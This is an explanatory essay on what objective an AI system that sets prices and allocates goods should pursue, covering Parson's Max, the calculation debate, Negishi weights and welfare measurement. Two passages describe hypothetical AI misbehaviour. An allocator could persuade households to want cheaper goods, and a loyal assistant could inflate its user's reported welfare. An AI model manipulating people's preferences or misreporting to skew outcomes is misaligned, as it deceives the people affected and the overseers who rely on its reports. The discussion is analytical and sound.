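# Whose Objective Should an AI That Sets Prices and Allocates Goods Pursue?

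## What does it mean for an AI to set prices and allocate goods?

An AI allocator is an AI system with authority over prices, or over who receives which goods, across a market, a public service or a whole economy. Today, markets do most of this. Millions of people buy and sell, and their trades determine prices and who gets bread, housing and medicine, with nobody in charge of the overall result. Governments and large firms override markets in places, with taxes, rationing and internal plans. An AI allocator would set prices or allocate goods deliberately and on a much larger scale. To do this, it needs an objective function, which is a formula that gives each possible outcome a score for the system to maximize. Writing that formula is a political act, even if the notation looks technical, because the formula determines whose gains are worth whose losses.

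Economists argued about central direction of this kind for most of the twentieth century, and recent progress in AI has revived the argument. The most careful modern version is a thought experiment about a machine called Max.

### Parson's Max

Parson (2020), in *Max*, asks whether an AI could run an economy better than markets do. He gives the AI, Max, unlimited computation, so it can solve any well-specified optimisation over billions of people and goods. He assumes this to set aside an old dispute about computing power, but he deliberately does not make the same assumption about data, which he calls "the weakest and most troublesome link".

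Max has authority over production and exchange, but scarcity remains because production uses up materials and part of what people want is status, whose supply can't be increased. Consumers therefore still have budgets, and goods still have prices. People also still choose what to eat, wear and do. Parson admits that he keeps this freedom partly because he dislikes being told what to consume, but his stronger reasons are that consumption choices are too close to basic liberty to give up and that free choices are the main source of information about what people prefer. People still work, and there are still firms with managers.

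What Max actually does all day is less obvious, and Parson works through three versions.

Quantity Max is an old-fashioned central planner with a perfect computer. It gives every firm a delivery of inputs and a quota of outputs, and all the flows across the economy match. Parson has two objections to this version, either of which would be enough for him to reject it, and neither is about the difficulty of the computation. The first is that managers know things about their own firms that Max does not, and they have some discretion, so they can meet the quota while cutting quality, skimming off materials or mistreating the staff. Economists call this an agency problem, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf, has interests of their own, and cannot be watched all the time. *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) gives the example of a factory with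 orders for 100 loaves of bread, which has every incentive to make 100 bad ones. More detailed instructions mostly lead to more sophisticated cheating. Max could tighten the rules until managers had no discretion left, but then there would seem to be little reason to employ them. The second objection is about liberty, because Quantity Max compels firms to produce and exchange, and might end up compelling people to work.

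Price Max sets all prices, including wages, but lets firms decide how to respond and workers choose their own jobs. If firms keep enough of their profits, managers have a reason to cut waste and improve the product, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the agency problems. But to get the prices right, Max has to know what the market would have revealed about resources, techniques and tastes, or find good substitutes for that knowledge. It also has to suppress black markets. Most of its prices would be about the same as those buyers and sellers would have reached themselves.

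Parson therefore prefers a version called Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm third parties. Buyer and seller agree on a price as they do now. Max then adds a tax or subsidy at the point of sale to account for externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the deal. Fossil fuels would carry a surcharge, for example, and health services a discount. Max would also adjust prices to remove monopolies' excess profits. This version is attractive because Max can use the price information the market already produces, and because people trade on terms they have chosen, subject to something resembling a value-added tax, which liberal democracies already accept.

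Parson acknowledges that the saving in information is smaller than it first looks. Traders who know that an adjustment is coming may game the price they post. One party may also know something the other doesn't, which makes the agreed price a poor starting point. Max then has to examine the transaction itself, and sometimes recalculate the price as Price Max would. Even in this mildest version, Max keeps a lot of power. A high enough tax amounts to a ban, and Parson expects Max's taxes to remove some products from commerce and put some firms out of business.

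### One hundred units, two people

A small example shows what the objective does and where prices come from. An AI allocator has 100 units of a good to divide between two people. Call their shares x1 and x2. The objective function is

w1 ln x1 + w2 ln x2

and the AI must respect a constraint, a limit on what it can choose: x1 + x2 = 100.

The natural logarithm, ln, represents the welfare each person gets from the good. It rises more and more slowly, so going from 10 units to 20 adds as much welfare as going from 40 to 80. The welfare weights, w1 and w2, determine how much a gain to one person counts compared with the same gain to the other.

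Giving the first person one more unit raises the score by about w1/x1, the slope of the first term, and giving the second person one more unit raises it by about w2/x2. If these two figures differ, the AI can improve the score by moving some of the good to the person with the higher one, so they are equal at the best division. Together with the constraint, this gives x1 = 100 × w1/(w1 + w2), and likewise for x2. With equal weights, each person gets 50, and with weights of 3 and 1, they get 75 and 25.

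At the best division, w1/x1 and w2/x2 both equal (w1 + w2)/100. This is the good's shadow price, the amount the objective would rise if one more unit were available. It is 0.02 when both weights are 1, and 0.04 when they are 3 and 1. The shadow price is measured in points on the objective's own scale, so doubling both weights doubles it without changing anyone's share. Large plans work the same way, with one shadow price for each scarce resource. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that planners can use shadow prices as accounting prices, and *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) places this result at the root of modern computational planning.

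Now suppose that instead of handing out goods, the AI posts a price of 0.04 per unit, gives the first person a budget of 3 and the second a budget of 1, and lets them buy what they want. If each spends the whole budget on the good, the first buys 3/0.04 = 75 units and the second buys 1/0.04 = 25. The AI would have assigned the same amounts directly with welfare weights of 3 and 1, so setting budgets can have the same effect as setting weights.

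An observer cannot infer the weights from the shadow price alone. Rescaling them from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5 leaves the division at 75 and 25 but lowers the shadow price back to 0.02, its value under equal treatment.

### The socialist calculation debate

The debate that Parson wanted to move past began in Vienna after the First World War. Otto Neurath thought the war had shown that a state could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises answered in 1920 that if the state owns all the land, machines and factories, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, he argued, a planner cannot tell which of many technically possible projects is worth its cost. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set their own prices by trial and error, posting a price, watching for shortages or surpluses, and adjusting. In the example above,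 with budgets of 3 and 1, a price of 0.03 would create a shortage, with requests for 133 units, and a price of 0.05 would create a surplus, with requests for only 80. By adjusting the price in response, a planner would arrive at 0.04 without knowing anything about logarithms.

Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the real difficulty comes before solving the planner's problem, which assumes a table of facts about what people want and what firms can make. No such table exists, because the facts are spread among millions of people, change from day to day, and are partly hard to put into words. Prices let people act on these facts anyway. In Hayek's example, which Daron Acemoglu (2023) retells in an essay on AI and planning, users of tin need to know only that tin has become more expensive, not why. Lange replied in an essay published after his death, where he called the market "a computing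 device of the pre-electronic age". By then, as Parson says, both sides were speculating about technology that did not exist, and the failures of Soviet planning soon made the debate look uninteresting.

AI has renewed interest in the debate over whether a planned economy can work, partly because neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle, as Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024) points out. In August 2026 the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu argued that AI could make a planned socialist economy realistic for the first time. INDEP, a network of researchers and activists who favour such planning, published an extract as *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026).

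The most developed argument on that side is about firms. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025) models a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can profit from the knowledge even if she falls out with the chain. A headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them. With two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of that return, before the multiplication, that she could get on her own. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination raises the return by more than 60 per cent.

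Hayek's point can be expressed as a restriction that the manager's knowledge cannot be passed to headquarters. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning a café it does not know how to run, so local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI lifts this restriction by turning know-how into data that headquarters can copy. AI also increases the number of outlets headquarters can track. In their formula for many managers, again with α at 0.2, the hurdle for λ is about 12 when headquarters can track ten outlets out of a hundred, and about 1.2 when it can track them all.

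One piece of evidence offered for the model is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. The other is the rise in the four largest firms' share of American retail sales, from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These facts fit the model, but they would also fit several other explanations, and most of the evidence predates the kind of AI the model is about.

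In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb argues that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to the outlets. An AI that gives a café owner headquarters' know-how in marketing and supply chains may leave her with no need for the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for that possibility but expect the gains from coordination to outweigh it where the outlets depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies, and he seems to be right. A retailer's planners buy from suppliers and sell to customers at prices that a market outside the firm helps to set, while the planner of an entire economy has no outside market to help set prices.

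That is also the sceptics' best argument. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post by Streetwise Professor replying to Sandbu, observes that an AI is supposed to learn preferences and costs from vast numbers of transactions, but once the AI makes the allocation decisions, "those transactions will never occur". Boettke and Giguère make the same point about prices in *Markets and Machines*, arguing that prices come out of exchange and don't exist beforehand for a machine to collect. New products are the hardest case. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched even though its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Samothrakis, who is sympathetic to planning, makes a similar point on technical grounds, arguing that a plan built on the input and output tables of 2023 would deliver, by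 2030, "a perfect 2023 economy".

The strength of this objection depends on which Max is meant. It is close to decisive against Quantity Max and serious for Price Max, but it mostly doesn't apply to Pigovian Max, because people still haggle and launch products nobody asked for before the tax is applied. Something like this hybrid already exists in electricity. American grid operators hold auctions in which generators offer power and buyers bid for it, place by place and sometimes in five-minute intervals. An optimisation algorithm allocates the power by turning these bids, from people with money at stake, into a schedule. Streetwise Professor, which is critical of planning, says the arrangement resembles Lange's scheme in crucial ways.

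Direct tests are scarce. Fernández Salguero simulated economies of 150 sectors and compared a computational planner with two kinds of market. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.27 and 0.31 for the markets. He also identified problems with the comparison. The planner could see the table of which industries supply which, but the market firms could not. In a typical simulated economy, about 41 per cent of sectors had no firms. He had also set the planner's score for rights violations to zero in advance. He therefore presents the results as evidence only about the simulation.

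So it remains unproven that AI could replace markets across a whole economy. There is a considerably stronger case that it could steer an economy through taxes and subsidies, or run large parts of one, and either would be enough to make its objective matter.

### Could it plan, and plan for what?

Nearly all of this debate concerns means rather than aims. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* explains that Mises took the aims of socialism as given and argued that planning could not achieve them. Lange thought it could. Whichever of them was right, someone still has to choose the weights in the two-person example. An AI with perfect data and unlimited computing power will find 50 and 50 as easily as 75 and 25, and more computation cannot determine which weights it should use. Parson thinks this choice should be made through democratic politics and tries to reduce it to four numbers,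 but worries that anyone who skewed those numbers would hold unprecedented power.

Acemoglu attributes the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s to Stalin's objective rather than to a failure to compute the right allocations. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain out of the region as he could, which a better computer would have helped him do.

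How hard it is to plan depends on what the plan is for. Parson notes that predicting what people will buy is easier than knowing what makes their lives go well, so an AI that aims at welfare needs data that an AI that aims at sales doesn't. Seizing grain takes even less information, since a ruler only has to know roughly where the grain is. Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for a planner who wants to give millions of people what each of them values, but a much smaller one for a ruler who doesn't care what they value.

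## Can the AI stay neutral by copying the market?

Telling an AI allocator to do whatever a competitive market would have done implicitly sets welfare weights, even if its designers never write any down. The designers could answer complaints by saying that the result came from supply and demand. Economic theory gives this approach some support, because under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. But "Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy" (Negishi, 1960) shows that such a market distributes goods exactly as a planner with a particular set of welfare weights would.

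### The welfare theorems

The attractive property of a market is Pareto efficiency, which means that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market is Pareto efficient in equilibrium, when supply matches demand for every good. This holds only if everyone has full information, there is a market for everything people care about, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and there are no externalities.

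The second theorem is roughly the converse of the first. Given some further technical conditions, a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation a government wants, as long as the government first redistributes wealth through lump-sum transfers, which don't depend on how anyone behaves.

Neither theorem helps with choosing between the many efficient allocations. In the two-person example, splits of 50 and 50, 75 and 25, and 99 and 1 are all Pareto efficient. Giving one person all 100 units is efficient too, because helping the other would require taking some from the first. The criterion excludes only divisions that leave some of the good unused.

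The Pareto criterion also counts some changes as improvements that many people would not. For example, it is a Pareto improvement if the ultra-rich get richer while people in misery stay exactly as miserable. The economist Greg Mankiw thinks everyone would agree that such a change is good for society. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) disputes this, because many people object to some kinds of inequality in themselves. An essay on Econlib, a site friendlier to markets, concedes that the criterion ignores distribution, but adds that every free trade meets it, because both parties gain and no one else is affected.

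*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how economists deliberately narrowed their criterion to Pareto efficiency. In the early twentieth century, many of them believed that people's welfare could be added up and that extra income does more for the poor than for the rich. Together these beliefs imply that total welfare is highest when incomes are equal. Lionel Robbins objected in 1932 that nobody can observe other people's satisfactions, let alone compare them, and the profession gradually gave up the comparison. So economists have already tried to give advice without judging between people, and it left them with little advice to give, a result Amartya Sen called a "small box".

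### Negishi's proof

Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where utility means an individual's welfare. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra welfare they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, so the rich get a higher weight.

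The two-person example shows this when worked backwards from the market. With incomes of 3 and 1 and a price of 0.04, the two people buy 75 and 25 units. One more unit of income would buy either of them 25 more units of the good. For the first person, who already has 75, each of those adds about 1/75 to welfare, so the marginal utility of income is 25/75, or 1/3. For the second, it is 25/25, or 1. The inverses are 3 and 1, the same welfare weights that led the AI to this division earlier.

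With logarithmic utility, each person's weight is proportional to their income. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article describes the method as multiplying a policy's effect on each person's utility by that person's wealth, then adding up the results.

When the weights are less obvious, the AI can also use Negishi's method to find them by guessing, checking everyone's budget and adjusting. Suppose it guesses 2 and 2. It gives each person 50 units, which cost 2 at the shadow price of 0.04. The first person has 1 left over and the second has overspent by 1, so the AI raises the first weight and lowers the second. It repeats this until the weights reach 3 and 1 and both people spend exactly what they have. The budgets stay the same throughout, and the method doesn't test whether they are fair.

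The ratio of 3 to 1 depends on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If marginal utility fell with the square of consumption, the same purchases would imply weights of 9 to 1. If a dollar were worth the same to everybody, the weights would be equal. So nobody can infer the weights from market data without also assuming how much a dollar benefits each person. But as long as a dollar does more for the poor, the implied weights favour the rich.

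### Climate models that copy the market

Some climate economists have used Negishi's weights in integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate, to calculate how far and how fast to cut emissions. One of the best known is RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang presented in 1996. A later version divides the world into 12 regions.

These models add up welfare across regions and assume that a dollar matters more to the poor. Without an adjustment, the plan with the highest total welfare would move income from rich regions to poor ones until they are equal. The modellers saw this as a problem, so they run the model once with no transfers between regions, calculate the marginal utility of consumption in each region, and use the inverses as weights in a second run. One group, whom Stanton quotes, wrote that without the weights climate change would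 be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Another modeller described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". With the weights, a dollar adds the same amount to the weighted total wherever it goes, so moving money from the United States to Africa gains nothing and the present distribution between regions stays as it is.

Stanton's main complaint is that the models are inconsistent. When they compare generations, they still assume that a dollar is worth less to richer people. Future people will probably be richer, so damage to them counts for less, which is a reason to cut emissions slowly. Between regions, the same assumption would be a reason to favour Africa, but the weights cancel it out. She also thinks that most people who use the results don't know this, partly because the technical descriptions refer to equalising "the shadow price of capital".

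Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, reran RICE with different weights. In 2025, the Negishi weight of the United States is roughly 70 times Africa's. (It would be about 17 times Africa's with logarithmic utility, but RICE assumes that marginal utility falls somewhat faster.) With a single world carbon price and no transfers, the best price for 2025 is $25 a tonne under Negishi weights and $29 under equal weights. When Lang set Africa's weight to zero and kept the others equal, the carbon price fell back almost exactly to its path under Negishi weights, and peak warming was again 3.00°C. In this model, copying the market leads to nearly the same climate policy as leaving Africans out and weighting everyone else equally, mainly because climate damage in Africa is so large relative to its economy.

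The $4 difference is small, and peak warming with equal weights is still 2.93°C. The effect is much larger if prices can vary by region. Equal weights then lead to a price of $338 in the United States and $5 in Africa, and total emissions are 21 per cent lower than with Negishi weights. However, Lang shows that equal weights would lower a uniform carbon price if poor regions bore more of the cost of cutting emissions and suffered less of the damage. All these figures come from one model, which ignores inequality within each region.

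Lang also describes the Negishi weights as "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights as "one person, one vote". In 2025, the world carbon price that would suit each region best is $64 for Africa, $30 for the United States and $7 for Russia. Under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is the average of the regions' preferred prices weighted by wealth, and the equal-weight price is roughly their average weighted by population.

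The designers of an AI that allocates goods can't use Nordhaus's defence of his model. He wrote in 2013 that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and carries no moral authority. He and a co-author added that they did not see the solution as the work of a world central planner. This defence is reasonable for a model, because a researcher can describe how markets behave without endorsing it. But an AI allocator is a central planner, and people have to pay the prices it calculates.

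They might argue instead that rich countries will never agree to large transfers, so there is no point in an objective that calls for them. Lang answers this well by putting the political limit into the constraints and leaving the weights alone. If transfers are impossible, the designers can tell the AI so, and it can still count everybody equally when it chooses among the remaining policies. All the equal-weight results above come from calculations of this kind.

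### Correcting only what markets get wrong

Parson considers a more modest form of neutrality, in which Max would only correct externalities, market power and gaps in information. He accepts that the case for markets rests on two convenient assumptions, that people's purchases show what is good for them and that Pareto efficiency is all that matters for social welfare. But he thinks a Max with this narrow role might be able to rely on them too. It could find excess profits in firms' accounts and estimate external harms from scientific evidence and from what people would pay to avoid them. It would have to add up harms to many people in a common unit, but Parson thinks it would not need to compare their welfare explicitly, and so might not need a social welfare function.

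On his account, this stops working when Max has to divide the surplus from a trade. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10 for something the seller would sell for as little as $6. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $4 gap is the surplus. Haggling or competition normally determines how they divide it, but an AI that knows both figures can set the price anywhere in the range. Parson points out that Max could split the surplus equally, or in the proportion the two would have reached without Max, without needing a social welfare function. It would need one if the split depended on who the parties were, for example if it charged poor buyers less.

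Copying the market doesn't help here, because with Negishi weights a dollar adds the same to the score whoever receives it. For a small sum like this, the AI has no reason to prefer one split to another. With equal weights and logarithmic utility, a dollar does three times as much good for a buyer with a third of the seller's income, so the buyer should get the whole $4. Reproducing the split the two would have reached by themselves also requires a judgment, though it sounds more neutral, because Max is supposed to remove market power. If the seller owns the only pharmacy in town, Max has to decide how much of the seller's usual share to treat as monopoly profit. An equal split avoids that difficulty, but someone still has to decide to equalize dollars rather than gains in welfare.

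Neutrality arguably fails even earlier, when Max puts a price on an externality. Imagine two households with incomes of $30,000 and $10,000, each living downwind of its own factory. The smoke does both the same harm, a loss of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. Each household would pay up to about 9.5 per cent of its income to be rid of the smoke, which is $2,855 for the richer one and $952 for the poorer. Suppose Max taxes each factory's smoke at the neighbouring household's willingness to pay. The tax near the richer household is then three times the other, because its income is three times as high. If a filter costs $2,000, the factory near the richer household installs one, while the other factory pays the tax and keeps polluting.

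Adding up dollars is a way of comparing people, although Parson is right that Max makes no explicit comparison of welfare here, because it only handles dollars. Stanton says of cost-benefit analysis in general that the comparison returns "through the back door".

There is still a serious argument for using willingness to pay. The poorer household would rather have $1,500 than clean air, so a $2,000 filter is a wasteful way to help it. If the factory skipped the filter and gave the household $1,500, both would be better off. But this only works if someone actually pays the household. If Max's tax goes to the treasury, the household gets the smoke and no money. Around 1940, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change should count as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they did. Sen replied that this test is redundant if compensation takes place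 and unconvincing if it doesn't.

Who pays whom depends on who has the right to the air. If the factory has a right to pollute, the poorer household would have to pay it to stop, and would offer at most $952. If the household has a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay the household to accept the smoke, and the household would take no less than $1,052. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, prove a similar result for the climate. Rules ranging from a "right to pollute" to a "right to no pollution" correspond to different welfare weights and different efficient allocations, which differ in who bears the costs of climate damage and of cutting emissions. Negishi weights implicitly reflect a mixture of these rights. This is a problem for the narrow version of Max, because "correct the externality" could mean several different things, and someone has to choose one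 before there is any surplus to divide.

### What markets have in their favour

Some defenders of markets agree that the AI can't be neutral. An essay from AIER, an American free-market institute, argues that nobody can demonstrate a single correct answer to whether a machine running the economy should value all lives the same or vary the value with age and productivity. But it concludes that people should keep the market instead of building the machine.

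The best reason to copy the market is that people can trade without agreeing about what matters in life. *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate*, a Daily Economy review of a book by Peter Boettke, Rosolino Candela and Tegan Truitt, describes people with "fundamentally different ideas about what it means to live well" who work out their conflicts by bargaining. If a congregation and a nightclub bid for the same building, the owner can accept either bid or refuse both, and nobody has to rule on whether worship is better than dancing. An AI with an explicit objective needs some way to score the two uses, which gives the losing side a reason to fight over the scoring. Hayek doubted that a democracy could ever reach as much agreement as a full plan requires.

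Markets also work without anyone writing the weights down. The implied weights depend on millions of incomes, which change as people switch jobs, save, inherit and go bankrupt. A rich person can outbid others but can't change everybody's weight by editing a file.

An AI that copies the market keeps only part of this advantage. People in a market don't have to agree on ends, but legislatures write the laws on property, inheritance and tax that affect their incomes and therefore the weights. The AI's designers also have to decide which market to copy. If they use the incomes of 2026, the AI will preserve the distribution of 2026, which a real market would have changed. If they update the incomes every year, the AI will accept whatever distribution emerges. But if it also sets wages, as Price Max would, it helps determine that distribution, so it is partly copying its own decisions. Pigovian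 Max has less of this problem, since people still bargain over wages and prices before it adds its taxes.

Every way of sharing out the goods without waste, then, implies some set of welfare weights, once we assume what a dollar is worth to each person. If 10 of the 100 units rot in a warehouse, no positive weights can make that the best outcome. People in a market may not have chosen or agreed with the weights it implies. Two people can have incomes of 3 and 1 without anybody having judged that one of them matters three times as much. But designers who know Negishi's result and copy the market anyway have chosen those weights over others.

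It is harder to say whether they should write the weights down. Stanton wants modellers to disclose them and suggests publishing results with and without them side by side, so that users can see what "optimal" depends on. But publishing a weight gives people a specific number to fight over and lobbyists a specific number to change, while people who would never agree on a number can often go on trading. Negishi's proof can't settle this, because the weights exist whether or not anyone publishes them.

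## How should the objective measure and weigh people's welfare?

Designers who write down the welfare weights must also decide whose welfare counts, what welfare consists of, and whether one scale can measure everything people care about. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's views into one decision, but *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), drawing on work by Seth Baum, argues that the theory cannot settle these questions. For instance, anyone who organises a ballot or a survey needs a list of participants before it starts.

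### Whose welfare counts

People have standing if the objective counts their welfare at all. In the two-person example, removing someone's standing means setting their weight to zero, so the AI gives all 100 units to the other person. In a real economy, it can be harder to see who lacks standing. An AI that allocates goods for one country may need copper from another, and it will pay the miners there enough to keep them digging. But if the miners have no standing, making the mine safer raises the score only if it yields more copper.

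People without standing can still count indirectly, because Parson wants Max's picture of each person's welfare to include what that person cares about beyond themselves. Suppose factories pollute a river that flows into a neighbouring country, where the waste does $5 million of harm a year to fishing villages. If the villagers have standing, Max taxes the factories $5 million. If only citizens have standing, and a million of them would each pay $1 to spare the villagers, the tax is $1 million. The villagers' protection then depends on how sympathetic and well informed the citizens upstream are.

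The designers must also decide whether animals' welfare counts in itself or only through human sympathy. Suppose a ban on cages for 10 million hens would cost egg buyers $20 million a year. If hens count only through human sympathy, the AI adds up what people would pay for the ban. If hens' welfare counts in itself, the designers must decide how much human benefit a hen's relief is worth. They can't get that value from people's purchases or interviews, or from biologists' measurements of stress and injury. Because there are so many hens, even a low value can justify the ban, since anything above $2 a year per hen would exceed the cost to egg buyers.

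Future people can't report their welfare either, and the AI's decisions affect how many of them there will be, since the prices of housing and childcare influence how many children people have. An objective that adds up welfare ranks 20 people at a level of 4 above 10 people at a level of 6, because 80 is more than 60, while one that averages welfare ranks the 10 higher. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that adding ranks a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which he called the repugnant conclusion. Averaging avoids this, but counts the birth of a happy child as a loss if the child is even slightly less happy than average.

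An objective can give people standing without giving them equal weight. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate systems such as power grids, treats equal weight as an optional requirement called anonymity. Under anonymity, the ranking of outcomes stays the same if two people swap places. Designers can drop this requirement if they can justify giving some people priority, but according to the tutorial, they should state the weights and the reasons in the specification.

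### What counts as being better off

The simplest way to measure people's welfare is to assume that they choose what is good for them. Economists call this revealed preference, and the case for markets already relies on it. Parson thinks the assumption is a good foundation for a liberal state, because otherwise somebody else usually decides what is good for you. He also thinks it is obviously false in many cases. People take addictive drugs, fail to save for retirement and regret not exercising, and many firms make their money from these lapses.

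Parson would therefore have Max use considered preferences, meaning what you would want if habit, impulse and other people's manipulation weren't distorting your judgment. This requires information about how you want to live, even when you don't live that way. Parson gives everyone a personal assistant called Mini-Max, which he models on a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Mini-Max watches what you do, asks how you feel about past choices and possible future ones, and keeps revising its model of your welfare. It gives the economy-wide Max only what Max needs to set prices and keeps the rest private.

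The obvious charge is paternalism. In Parson's example, you order another drink and the price has gone up because Mini-Max has learned that you want to drink less. Parson replies that Max can only change prices, not forbid anything. Max might also put the extra money towards your health care or retirement.

This helps, but the same surcharge restricts some people more than others. A $10 surcharge that a lawyer barely notices may in practice be a ban for a cleaner, so Max would have to adjust it to income to leave both equally free. It can also be unclear which preference is the considered one. Someone may want a drink at ten in the evening and regret it at eight the next morning, but the morning view isn't always wiser, since people also regret having been too careful. The charge of paternalism is much weaker if you asked for the surcharge yourself and can cancel it, say with a day's notice,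 than if Mini-Max inferred that you would want it.

Mini-Max would have another problem even if nobody minded the paternalism. Parson wonders how you could be sure that it worked only for you and didn't quietly favour Amazon or Google. But an assistant that is completely loyal to its user has a reason to exaggerate that user's welfare. If the first person's assistant in the two-person example with equal weights triples every welfare figure it reports, the effect is the same as tripling that person's weight. The division moves from 50 and 50 to 75 and 25.

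Max could try to prevent this by rescaling everyone's scores so that each person's best possible outcome scores 1 and their worst scores 0. Hall and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Two people face three plans. The first plan costs them 2 and 4, the second 4 and 2, and the third 3 each. After rescaling, the first two plans tie. If only the third plan's costs change, to 1 and 8, the new ranges break the tie in favour of the first plan. So an assistant could change the decision by misreporting how its user feels about a plan that nobody will adopt.

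Measuring needs avoids some of this, because an official can check whether a family has heating. Neurath favoured something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, a supplement to its entry on him, he argued in the early 1910s that nobody could measure even one person's pleasure in units, let alone compare those units between people. He proposed describing people's conditions of life instead: what they eat, how they live, how much they work and read, how often they fall ill, and how much time they spend walking, worshipping or enjoying art.

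The weakness of a list like this is that somebody has to decide what goes on it, and people value different things. Someone who never goes for a walk may lack parks or may just prefer to read. Considered preferences account for such differences better, but they are easier to fake than needs. A sensible objective might rely on needs when allocating food, shelter and medicine, where people differ less and mistakes do more harm, and on preferences for most other things.

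### An AI that changes what people want

An AI that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences can raise the score by giving people what they want, or by getting them to want something that takes fewer resources to provide. Suppose a household wants a house with a garden, which takes 40 more units of resources than a flat. A year of well-chosen recommendations would take 1 unit and persuade the household that gardens are a nuisance. If the objective counts only the preferences people end up with, it favours persuading the household. An AI that learns by trial and error may well discover this if persuasion works, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

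Parson touches on a mild version of this. He expects Max to recommend products, which could make its planning easier by making consumption more predictable, but he worries that this could also slowly erode people's agency. Something similar happens without AI. The philosopher Jon Elster compared people who stop wanting what they can't have to the fox who decides that the grapes are sour, and Sen has argued that very poor people may report being content because they have learned to expect little. An AI allocator that relied on their reports would underestimate their needs.

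Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change doesn't help, because the household that now dislikes gardens will sincerely say yes. The designers could instead have the AI use people's original preferences. The wish for a garden would then still count, but so would many preferences that people have good reason to outgrow. In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Cornell's Aaron Benanav points out that having a child, emigrating or committing to a vocation changes what a person values. If the objective kept preferences fixed, a school would get no credit for teaching children to love something they had never heard of.

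A better rule would let preferences change but score each plan by the preferences people would have had without the AI's persuasion, so that the AI gets no credit for changes it caused by persuasion. This requires forecasting how people would have developed otherwise, which is hard when the AI sets every price they see. Needs are useful here too, because persuasion can't remove a person's need for food.

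### Can one scale hold everything?

All of these measures still have to be combined into one score. Neurath denied that this was possible. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) recounts the example he used in 1919. Two factories make the same quantity of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, the factory with lower costs wins. A socialist planner who wants to do right by future generations has to ask whether solar heat or water power will replace coal, and whether burning coal now will cause thousands to freeze later. Neurath saw no way to reduce such considerations to a common unit.

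Mises and Hayek took this as an admission of defeat, because they thought a planner without market prices lacked a common unit. Mises accepted that money doesn't measure some things, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a power station would spoil, but he saw nothing that could replace money.

Martinez-Alier and colleagues reply that people can compare things rationally without a common unit. A valley can be a good site for a dam but a bad place to lose a forest, and no fact about the valley determines whether it is good overall. They would use a table to show how well each option meets each criterion and leave the final choice to judgment and debate.

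Benanav has designed an economic system around this idea. He criticises capitalism for making profit the single criterion, and in *Más allá del capitalismo* (2025) he adds that a socialism that maximised output would repeat the mistake. *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025) outlines his alternative, which sets aside perhaps 20 per cent of the economy's resources for investment and divides them between elected boards, one for each sector. Experts first rule out projects that cost more and deliver less than others. He says technical reasoning can't settle the choice between the remaining projects, so the board votes. It might have to choose, for example, between building new public housing to a high standard and retrofitting old buildings, which would be less comfortable but better for the environment.

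The standard reply is that the boards still make trade-offs even if they decline to write them down. In *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (Cato Unbound, 2019), the economist Tyler Cowen says of real-world policy that "we must indeed choose". In Neurath's example, a planner who picks the second factory uses 100 extra workers to save 60 tons of coal, and so treats a ton as worth at least the labour of 1.67 workers.

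A planner who never works out these figures can easily contradict himself. Suppose that in another town he refuses to use 30 extra workers to save 60 tons of coal, so he values a ton there at less than half a worker. If he reversed both decisions, he would burn the same total amount of coal and free 70 workers for other work. Unless the two towns differ in some way that matters, those 70 people's work is wasted, however much one values coal.

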